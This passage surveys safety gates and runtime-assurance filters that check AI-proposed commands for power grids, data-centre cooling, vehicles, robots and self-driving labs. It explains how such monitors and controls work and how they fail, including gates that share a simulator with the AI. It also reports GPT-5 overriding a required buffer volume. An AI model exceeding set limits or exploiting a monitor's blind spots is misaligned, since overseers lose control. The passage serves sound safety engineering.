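Language models are poor at calculating the state of a grid themselves. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models estimated the flows on standard test grids, either alone or by calling a *solver*, a program that solves the grid's physical equations. The researchers varied the loads so that the models couldn't recall published answers. The models alone were wrong by an average of 2 to 5 MW per line on a grid with 14 connection points, and by 54 to 99 MW on one with 118. An error as large as the latter could easily hide the 40 MW overload in the two-line example.

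With the solver, the average error was below 0.003 MW. A small error was expected because the solver also supplied the correct answers, but the result shows that the models reported the solver's numbers accurately. From this, Rojas and colleagues derive the design rule that an AI system should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it has passed an explicit check.

Another test involved charging schedules for electric cars. GPT-4o, working alone, left 209 kWh of requested energy undelivered per day, compared with 28 kWh for the solver. The average peak load of GPT-4o's schedules was 77 kW at a site with a 50 kW limit. Its schedules cost slightly less, $95 compared with $101, because they delivered less energy, so a gate that ranked schedules only by cost would have placed them above the solver's.

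Repairing a grid is harder than reading its state. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o 39 scenarios, most of them with a fault such as an overloaded line or a failed generator. With a solver and repeated attempts, it removed every violation in 17 of them. Without the solver and with only one attempt, it did so in three. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. The success rate with the solver fell from 62 per cent on the smallest grid to 23 per cent on the largest.

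Newer models do much better. Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *RestoreBench*, tested seven models on overstressed grids for which the standard calculation could find no workable operating state. The models could change generator voltage targets, switch devices that support the voltage, and adjust transformers. In one arrangement, a model wrote its whole list of actions in advance. In another, it could try each action in a simulator and see the result. These are the success rates on 46 cases from a grid with 89 connection points:

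| Model | Without simulator feedback | With simulator feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% |

Feedback raised GPT-5.6 Sol's median time per case from 59 to 93 seconds, and the average cost with feedback was $0.47. Splitting the work among three roles, all filled by the same model, roughly doubled the cost and could not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 per cent success rate. DeepSeek's success rate fell to 15 per cent with this split. Each arrangement ran only once per case, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

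A score of 100 per cent doesn't mean the resulting grids were safe. Mansutti and colleagues reported voltages separately and left voltage limits out of the definition of success, so a case could count as solved with some voltages outside the normal range. They also selected only cases that could be solved in ten or fewer actions.

The same simulator gave the models feedback and scored them, which is fine for a benchmark but a weakness in a gate. If an AI can try out its commands in a simulator and submit only those that work, a gate that uses the same simulator will rarely reject any. Most of the remaining errors will be ones the simulator can't show. A second model of the grid, or measurements from different sensors, would make the gate more independent.

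A simplified model of a power grid can miss important problems with a plan for disconnecting lines. When fire risk is high, some utilities shut off lines to avoid starting wildfires, and operators may then disconnect a few more to relieve the rest of the grid. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write such plans, then tested them with *AC power flow*, a fuller calculation that includes voltages. The calculation found no workable state for half of the plans the model wrote before fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on an optimisation program's answers, the failure rate fell below 10%.

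That optimisation program used the simplified DC calculation. If the gate also used only that calculation, neither the AI nor the gate would detect voltage problems. Chehade and Zhu check the wording of a plan first, then whether the lines are available and few enough, then the simplified flows. The fuller calculation is the only step that can reveal voltage problems, but it is optional and comes last. If no plan passes, the system falls back on a default such as opening no more lines, which is safe only if the grid does not need immediate action.

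### Google's cooling controller

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes an AI controller with two layers of checks that Google, which owns the laboratory, put in charge of real cooling equipment in 2018. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors in a data centre and predicted how different cooling settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings it was unsure about and chose the most efficient of those that met the operators' safety limits. The on-site control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time, and a conventional controller was the backup if the AI system failed.

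The second check could stop a bad command even if the cloud software had a fault. It would help less if both layers relied on the same faulty sensor. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months, but it didn't say how many commands either layer had rejected. Cooling is also a fairly low-risk first use, because a building warms slowly and operators can usually reverse a bad setting before it does harm.

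*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials, run with the building-equipment company Trane, at two facilities outside Google. The AI controller cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one and 13 per cent at the other. Jim Gao, who had led the data-centre project, co-founded Phaidra to sell similar controllers to industrial customers.

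### Official guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

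This counts against using a language model as the checker at a safety gate, since deciding whether a command is safe is a safety decision, but it doesn't rule out using one to propose commands. A fixed calculation such as TwinGridShield's avoids that problem. However, the agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. TwinGridShield sends only the commands it rejects to a person, so a plant that followed this advice might add human approval for some of the commands that pass.

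CISA and its partners also recommend testing AI systems away from the live plant, first on simple test equipment and later on realistic systems that include real hardware. Operators should be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control, and should practise checking the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses. These checks address a weakness of all digital twins, which start from the plant's own measurements. The agencies also prefer having the plant send data out to the AI system to giving it a permanent connection into the plant.

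### A gatekeeper for any action

Some researchers want to extend this kind of gate from power grids to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be a bound on the probability of harm. TwinGridShield's grid model, list of limits and monitor are simple versions of these three components.

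A world model will often be uncertain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a gate should handle that uncertainty. The gate assigns a probability to each of several theories of how the world works, based on the evidence, and multiplies that probability by the chance of harm if the theory is true. Its estimate is the chance of harm under the theory with the highest product.

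Suppose an AI proposes opening a valve, and there are three theories about the condition of the pipe behind it. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The pipe is partly blocked | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| The pipe is cracked | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.9 per cent, so a gate with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the command. The cautious gate assumes the pipe is cracked, estimates the chance of harm at 60 per cent and refuses. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent observations, this estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, provided the true theory is among those considered. Such caution can also block commands that are probably safe, as it does here with one that would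 do no harm about 99 times in 100. More evidence, such as an inspection of the pipe, could rule out the crack and let the command through.

The proposal is still at the research stage. Bengio and colleagues tested their method only in a simple game in which an agent chooses among options that may explode. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the mathematical tools for a gatekeeper and try them in areas such as energy. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and could judge other AI systems' actions.

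Critics object that most settings where people want to use AI have no adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies only to the model, and that researchers lack the models and measurements to prove much about something as complicated as the human body. A power grid has known equations and a list of its equipment, but nobody has listed all the ways an AI system can affect the world when it sends messages, writes software and hires people.

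Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can be cautious and allow for a range of outcomes where knowledge is missing, and developers can start with narrow uses. This is a good answer for a grid or a reactor, where engineers can often estimate the error in a rating or measurement and set a margin to match. Even there, Rafy's gate let through 30 per cent of dangerous actions when the real ratings were 20 per cent below the model's. In an open setting, nobody knows how large a margin to add, and a range wide enough to be safe may block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues' mathematical bound doesn't solve this problem, because it no longer holds if the true theory isn't among those considered.

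## Filtering continuous control while the machine runs

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 40 metres while someone spends two seconds approving a command. The software that controls a car, aircraft or robot may issue ten or more commands a second, so nobody can approve them one at a time. The gate has to become a filter that checks every command. Because the machine keeps moving after a command is blocked, the filter also needs a replacement command ready.

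Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter between the main controller and the machine. The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, because the filter uses only the machine's state and the proposed command. This makes the method attractive for AI, since engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they retrain the AI, and a more complicated AI doesn't make the filter harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

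### Switching to a fallback

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s. An untrusted controller proposes each command, and a monitor predicts the state the machine would reach. If the machine could still be kept safe from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, a switch hands control to a *fallback controller*, which is simple enough for engineers to trust.

The monitor has to detect danger before a rule is broken. A car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes can slow it by only 5 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a crash. The car is already outside the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the system can still avoid harm.

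Suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the AI commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 metres. The command is safe only if the road is clear for at least 42.8 metres. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the fallback brakes.

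The car needs more room to stop when the monitor checks less often. If the monitor checked only once a second, the car could cover 21 metres and reach 22 m/s before it could brake, and it would need 69.4 metres in total to stop.

For a car on a straight road, engineers can write the safe set as a formula. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, call this an explicit safe set. For a more complicated machine, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and see whether the machine stays safe. This implicit method needs no formula for the safe set, but the computer has to repeat the simulation at every check.

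### Making the smallest correction

Simplex passes the AI's commands through unchanged until the last moment, then replaces them entirely. A filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes earlier and changes each command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe.

For the car, let *d* be the gap to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. The barrier function is the gap minus the braking distance:

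*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

This is the car's margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. As the car moves, the gap shrinks at *v* metres per second, and an acceleration *u* lengthens the braking distance by *vu*/*b* metres per second, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*

The filter requires d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*, where the constant *γ* sets how fast the car may use up its margin. Substituting the first expression into the second and solving for *u* gives the largest acceleration allowed:

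*u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

With *γ* = 1 per second, a car's 20-metre margin may shrink at no more than 20 m/s. It shrinks at exactly that rate if the car holds its speed, so the limit on acceleration is zero. The table compares the two methods when the AI keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s² at a speed of 20 m/s.

| Gap | Margin *h* | Barrier limit on acceleration | What the barrier filter applies | What Simplex applies |
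|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.5 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

When the margin reaches zero, the limit is −*b*, which is full braking. So a car that starts inside the safe set never needs to brake harder than it can.

The barrier filter gives a smoother ride but interferes sooner. At 20 m/s it starts to reduce the AI's request once the gap falls below 68 metres, compared with 42.8 metres for Simplex. Raising *γ* to 10 per second lowers that threshold to 42.8 metres, but the car then brakes almost as abruptly as it does under Simplex.

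A real machine usually has several commands and several limits, so Ravaioli and colleagues' filter solves a small optimisation problem at each check to find the permitted command closest to the one requested. The formulas need many derivatives, which are tedious to work out by hand, so their software calculates them automatically. They demonstrated the filter on simulated spacecraft that had to inspect another spacecraft without hitting it.

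### Black-Box Simplex

An ordinary Simplex design depends on engineers proving in advance that the fallback works. This is easy for a car that brakes in a straight line, but there is no direct method for machines whose motion follows nonlinear equations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans during operation. For the car, each check would go like this:

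1. The AI proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. A fallback planner, which nobody has verified, writes a complete plan that begins with this command. The car might accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake until it stops and then stay there.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan. If the car stays clear of obstacles throughout, the new plan replaces the one in storage.
4. The car carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes that command from it.

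If the new plan would cause a crash, or the checker doesn't finish in time, the car continues with its old plan, which in this case is to brake. The old plan was safe when the checker stored it, and the car has followed it since, so what remains of it is still safe. Mehmood and colleagues apply this reasoning to every check to prove that the system stays safe whatever the AI and the planner do.

The proof assumes a safe plan to start from, a correct checker and an accurate model of the machine. If wind or other disturbances matter, the checker has to account for every disturbance that the model allows. The last command in the plan must also be safe to repeat forever. A car can meet this condition by staying parked, but aircraft can't stop in the air, so a group of them might end its plan by flying in circles that don't cross.

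A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety proof, but the car would make no progress. A second theorem therefore shows that the AI keeps full control provided that each of its commands leaves a way to safety, the planner finds one, and the checker recognises it.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on 15 simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle from different sides. The neural networks flying them caused a collision when their commands went unchecked. With the checks, all 15 crossed in a pattern resembling a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

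### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The best evidence from real use comes from aircraft flown by human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it takes over the instant the path touches the terrain profile, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

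Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor ordered him three times to recover, but he was unconscious. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive who says it has saved at least that many. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the page is older. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin also credits the system with saving an F-22 pilot in June 2020, so these figures appear to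 leave out at least one rescue.

The US Navy is preparing to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Super Hornets already have a system that warns the pilot about terrain, but a warning doesn't help a pilot who can't respond, as the Arizona case shows. In a budget request quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy said Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal accidents over the past two decades.

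The saves are strong evidence that a filter can take over in time, but they don't give a success rate. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL, a developer of Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Judging the system also requires knowing how often it pulled up unnecessarily and how often an equipped aircraft still crashed. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary, which matters to pilots who fly low on purpose, but waiting until the last moment leaves less room for an error in the map or the predicted path.

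It's also uncertain how far the record applies to AI. A filter can work without identifying who is flying, but pilots rarely dive at the ground, while a badly trained controller might constantly issue commands that the filter has to correct. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS. An AI system shouldn't be able to, because the filter is there to constrain it.

### A learned controller on a real robot

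*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to a neural network that drove a wheeled delivery robot. The network had learned by imitating a person steering the robot by hand. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as it might have to on a pavement. Two conventional path-following programs served as fallbacks, and the researchers had calculated in advance where each could recover.

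The robot completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 41 centimetres. The fallbacks took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The researchers didn't report the same runs without the filter, so the network might have stayed within a metre anyway.

Their tests with deliberate faults are more informative. In these tests, a conventional program, not the network, drove the robot. At each check, the monitor predicts where the robot will be if it continues with the proposed command for a set time. In a simulation based on the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within a metre in every run. On the real robot, the same prediction time failed badly. The table adds up the results for three circular tracks and three arrangements of the fallbacks.

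| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers by a fallback | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot could not recover from some of the positions calculated to be recoverable. Using a longer look-ahead time made the fallback take over sooner, which left room for these errors. But the researchers chose that time by experiment, so the proof no longer covers the robot as it ran. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip and delay to the equations instead.

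The monitor was fast enough for the robot, which needed a new command every 50 milliseconds. Over 81,749 checks on the circular tracks, the monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

The same approach may extend to larger AI models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a Simplex layer to vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models, and keeping those models from controlling the machine directly. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

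### How filters fail

In the braking example, an error in the monitor's model can quickly lead to a crash. If the road is wet, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s² while the monitor still uses 5 m/s² in its calculations. With 42.8 metres of clear road, it lets the AI accelerate. At the next check the fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

Sensor faults do similar damage. If the distance sensor overstates the distance by three metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s even on a dry road. The AI and the filter may well rely on the same sensor, so one fault can give both the wrong distance. Auto GCAS also depends on its navigation data and terrain map, and couldn't avoid a mast missing from the map unless it could detect it another way.

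Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst, but then the safe set may become too small to be useful. If they assumed brakes of only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 104 metres of clear road before the AI could accelerate. In city traffic, the fallback would control the car most of the time. Several fallbacks help somewhat, because each can recover from states that another can't. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations with two fallbacks, the faulty driving program kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

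A machine near the edge of its safe set may also *chatter*, or switch rapidly between normal and corrected commands. For example, a car in traffic might brake and accelerate several times a second because its measured gap keeps crossing the limit. Chattering makes control worse and wears out the hardware. One remedy is to return control to the AI only when the machine is well inside the safe set, though the AI then has to wait longer to regain control.

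Some tasks have no safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but not on a railway crossing. Aircraft can circle only until their fuel runs low, so circling just gives people time to step in. There can also be no command that meets all of a barrier filter's limits, for instance when a car must brake for an obstacle and a lorry is close behind.

### Commands that are safe now but ruin the mission

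A delivery robot may turn into an empty street without endangering anyone, but then have too little charge left to finish its round. A filter that checks only for collisions would allow the turn. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor that also checks whether the vehicle can still complete its task. Before each command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead to check that the vehicle can reach its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

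They tested it in a driving simulator with deliberately faulty commands, such as ones that skipped a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times. Vehicles completed 44 per cent of missions both without a filter and with a Simplex filter that considered only driving safety. With the mission monitor, they completed 73 per cent, and the share of runs that entered a restricted area fell from 31 to 15 per cent. In a smaller test with commands from a neural network trained to drive on a motorway, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

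Here too, success depended on how far ahead the monitor looked. It rose from 52 per cent with one step to 72 per cent with four, and looking further added almost nothing. With four steps, the monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of good commands in runs without faults. That rate is uncertain, since the reported averages are consistent with only six runs per setting. The researchers wrote both the faults and the rules the monitor used to detect them, so it might do worse with faults they had not anticipated.

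The fallback was the weaker part. It took over in all 30 of the monitor's failed missions without saving them, although in nine of these the monitor detected the problem late or not at all. The fallback could only slow down and keep to its lane, which can't make up for a missed checkpoint. Tsai and Hariri suggest adding a way to replan the mission. That would probably help, but it would also make the fallback much harder to verify.

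## Checking AI-planned experiments before they run

A laboratory robot may move too fast for anyone to approve each motion, but there is usually time to check its protocol (the list of steps in the experiment) before the robot starts. Such checks matter most in *self-driving laboratories*, where an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI uses the results to plan the next ones.

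Experiments use up their materials even when everything goes well. Once a robot has mixed a sample with a reagent, nobody can recover the original sample, which is a serious loss if it was the last of a patient's tissue. A reaction can continue after the robot stops, and nobody can put an escaped vapour or bacterial culture back in its container. Mistakes also break equipment. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024), Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a powder-dispensing machine at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its glass door has broken more than once because a programmer left out the command to open it.

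### From protocol to robot instructions

An AI system usually writes a protocol in general terms, and other software turns it into commands for particular machines. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes one such program. If a protocol calls for adding solvent to a reactor, the software looks up which tubes, valves and pumps connect the solvent container to the reactor, chooses a route, calculates how many pump cycles will deliver the volume, and sends the commands. The same protocol can therefore run on different equipment, but each translation can introduce errors.

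A command can be valid code and still cause damage. In one of Wattoo and colleagues' tests, someone lowered a robot arm's pickup height for a vial from 0.10 to 0.08. The robot accepted the new value, but the arm then drove the vial into the platform and broke it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

The limits built into each machine give only partial protection. They may stop a hotplate from exceeding its maximum temperature, but the hotplate can't detect that someone has put a plastic bottle on it.

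### A heating step in six phases

*Safe-SDL* borrows its main idea from databases, where a transaction either completes fully or has no effect. Its protocol, CRUTD (Create, Read, Undergo, Test, Do), ends with a confirmation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI plans to dissolve a salt in water at 75 °C in a plastic bottle rated to 80 °C.

1. *Create.* The AI requests a temperature of 75 °C. The system logs the request and the AI's reasons for it.
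2. *Read.* The system reserves the hotplate and the bottle so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. *Undergo.* A digital twin simulates the whole heating step. It predicts that the hotplate will stay hot after it switches off, so the water will peak at 84 °C before it settles at 75 °C.
4. *Test.* The system compares the simulation with the written limits. Because 84 °C is above the bottle's rating, the request fails and the hotplate stays off. The AI then proposes slower heating, for which the twin predicts a peak of 77 °C, and this request passes.
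5. *Do.* The system sends the commands and compares the sensor readings with the prediction. If the bottle holds only half as much water as the records show, the temperature will rise about twice as fast, and the system should stop heating.
6. *Confirm.* The system checks that the water has reached 75 °C, within a set tolerance, and releases the hotplate and the bottle.

The fourth phase is the gate. A simple rule comparing the requested temperature with the bottle's rating would have passed the first request, since 75 °C is below 80 °C. The simulation finds the problem because it covers the whole temperature path. *Safe-SDL* also calls for the system to allow for uncertainty. If the predicted peak could be wrong by 4 °C, a peak of 77 °C is too close to the limit, and the AI should choose a lower target.

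The twin can still pass a bad request. If it models only the water, it will miss that the base of the bottle, which touches the hotplate, gets hotter than the water. If a technician has swapped in a bottle rated to 60 °C without updating the records, both the simulation and the limits will be wrong. More simulation wouldn't catch the swap, but scanning a barcode on the bottle during the Read phase would.

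During the Do phase, *Safe-SDL* adds a barrier-function filter, the method that limited the car's acceleration in the previous section. For a reactor, the filter limits how fast the temperature can rise as it nears the maximum. This works only while the cooling system can remove heat faster than the reaction produces it. Once it can't, no command will keep the temperature below the maximum, so the simulation has to detect the problem before the chemicals are mixed.

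The confirmation that a step worked can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound, so mass spectrometry couldn't distinguish the two. The system treated the step as successful, continued to the next reactions and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which responds to a molecule's structure and so can distinguish compounds that have the same mass.

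### What "rollback" can mean

If a phase fails, *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback". This is easy before the Do phase begins, because the system has changed only its own records and can simply cancel the request and release the equipment.

Once heating has started, the system can let the water cool, but cooling won't restore a softened bottle or a protein that has lost its shape. If two chemicals have begun to react, an operator may be able to stop the reaction by adding a third. Sometimes the operator can only contain the mixture and dispose of it safely.

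In *UniLabOS*, a rollback restores only the inventory record. When a robot moves material, the software updates its inventory only after the devices, and sensors where available, confirm the move. If they don't, it restores the old record and reports an error. Suppose a pump is meant to move all 10 ml from one bottle to another but jams after 6 ml. The restored record would show 10 ml in the first bottle, which now holds only 4 ml, and the next simulation would start from that error. The operator needs to measure both bottles and enter the actual amounts.

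Stopping an experiment isn't always safe. Wattoo and colleagues designed their tool, RABIT, to halt an experiment as soon as it detects a violation, as the Hein Lab had asked. But they warn that a halt could leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it. Cutting all power to a reactor could also stop its stirring and cooling. Each step therefore needs its own plan for stopping safely, ideally one tested on the digital twin before the step begins.

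Carrying out a step gradually can make it possible to stop partway. In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an AI proposes injecting a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If something goes wrong after three minutes, about nine-tenths of the catalyst is still outside the reactor, although the catalyst already added will keep working.

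### Proposals and evidence

*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention that prevented a runaway reaction, and links it to UniLabOS, but doesn't name the reaction or give any measurements. The example isn't among the four demonstrations in *UniLabOS*, which cover liquid handling, a two-step synthesis, battery electrolytes and water electrolysis. In the electrolysis demonstration, the software switched the equipment to a gentler mode when sensors detected impure water, but it did this during the run rather than checking the plan beforehand.

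The two papers use CRUTD differently. In *UniLabOS* it stands for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, a set of operations for tracking materials. The software simulates commands before sending them, but the paper only describes checks for collisions, impossible movements and wrong volumes. These checks don't predict the heat from a reaction, which the catalyst example needs.

*Safe-SDL* is labeled Version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to later versions. It proposes measuring how often a system blocks safe operations and how quickly it responds to hazards, but reports neither. Its six-phase design is sensible, but evidence that such checks work has to come from other sources.

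### Two checks in working laboratories

RABIT checks each command in a Python script just before the device receives it. It has eleven general rules, such as not moving an arm into a machine whose door is closed, and four specific to the Hein Lab, such as adding liquid to a container only after the solid. After each command, it compares the state the devices report with the expected state. For robot arms, an optional simulator checks the whole path for collisions.

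To test it, Wattoo and colleagues asked a collaborator to act as an inexperienced programmer and introduce errors into working scripts. Most of these tests used cheap robot arms and mock equipment. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 errors at first, 12 after the researchers improved it, and 13 with the simulator. The misses had several causes:

| Error | Why RABIT missed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms collide | The arms use separate coordinate systems | Move one arm at a time, or give each its own zone |
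| A held vial hits the platform | RABIT modelled the arm without the vial | Include the vial in the arm's dimensions |
| An arm fails to pick up a vial and carries on | No sensor shows whether the gripper is holding anything | A pressure sensor or camera |
| An arm silently skips a position it can't reach | RABIT didn't check the resulting path | Simulate the whole path |

The first result, 50 per cent, is probably the best guide to how RABIT would do on new errors, because the researchers improved the system after seeing which errors it had missed. Without the simulator, the improved version caught all six errors that threatened expensive equipment, but only one of three that would just have wasted chemicals. The errors came from a person, and an AI system might make different ones.

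The rules themselves can contain errors. A researcher at the Hein Lab spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, then about four more debugging with its developers. One mistake was a minus sign in a coordinate that should have been positive, which would make a gate protect the wrong part of the room.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a different kind of check, on a much larger scale. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures and returned the results to GPT-5, which planned the next round. Over six months and 480 plates of small wells, the cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the best published result.

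Each design had to pass a *schema*, a set of rules written in code, before it could run. The schema checked the layout of the plate, the control samples, the number of repeats, and whether each reagent was available in an allowed volume. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, and GPT-5 could only fill in the mixtures. This restriction may have prevented more accidents than the schema did, because GPT-5 could not, for example, move a robot arm into a closed door.

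Two of the 480 plates, or 0.4 per cent, had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more than the intended 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to stop this happening again. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate made no protein. The team found both flaws after the plates had run. A wrong design that still made some protein would have been harder to notice, so the true number of flawed plates may be higher.

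These false passes were cheap. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times, using about 6 ml of liquid in total. At the $1,676 per litre implied by the earlier published recipe, the ingredients for a plate cost about $10, excluding the plate itself and machine time. A 0.4 per cent rate of false passes is excellent when a whole plate of sugar and cell extract costs $10, but it would be alarming for reactions that could burst a vessel.

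### Language models as safety checkers

AutoLabs, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, relies partly on a language model to check its own work. Rock-Torcivia (2026) explains in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robot that prepares chemical samples. It then returns the finished protocol to the language model with a checklist covering units, timing, transfers between plates and similar details. The model can repeat the check until it finds no remaining errors.

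The model's confidence is weak evidence because the same model wrote the plan and checked it. Jin and colleagues found, using medical images, that models often accept their own wrong answers even in a fresh session. But the checklist directs the model's attention to particular mistakes, and it made the procedures more accurate. Checks without a list were better at finding wrong chemical amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps.

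The researchers tried 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments and ran each version ten times. The robot's software accepted the final version's instructions every time for four of the experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. Acceptance shows that the instructions were in the right format, but it doesn't show that the chemistry was right. The robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments.

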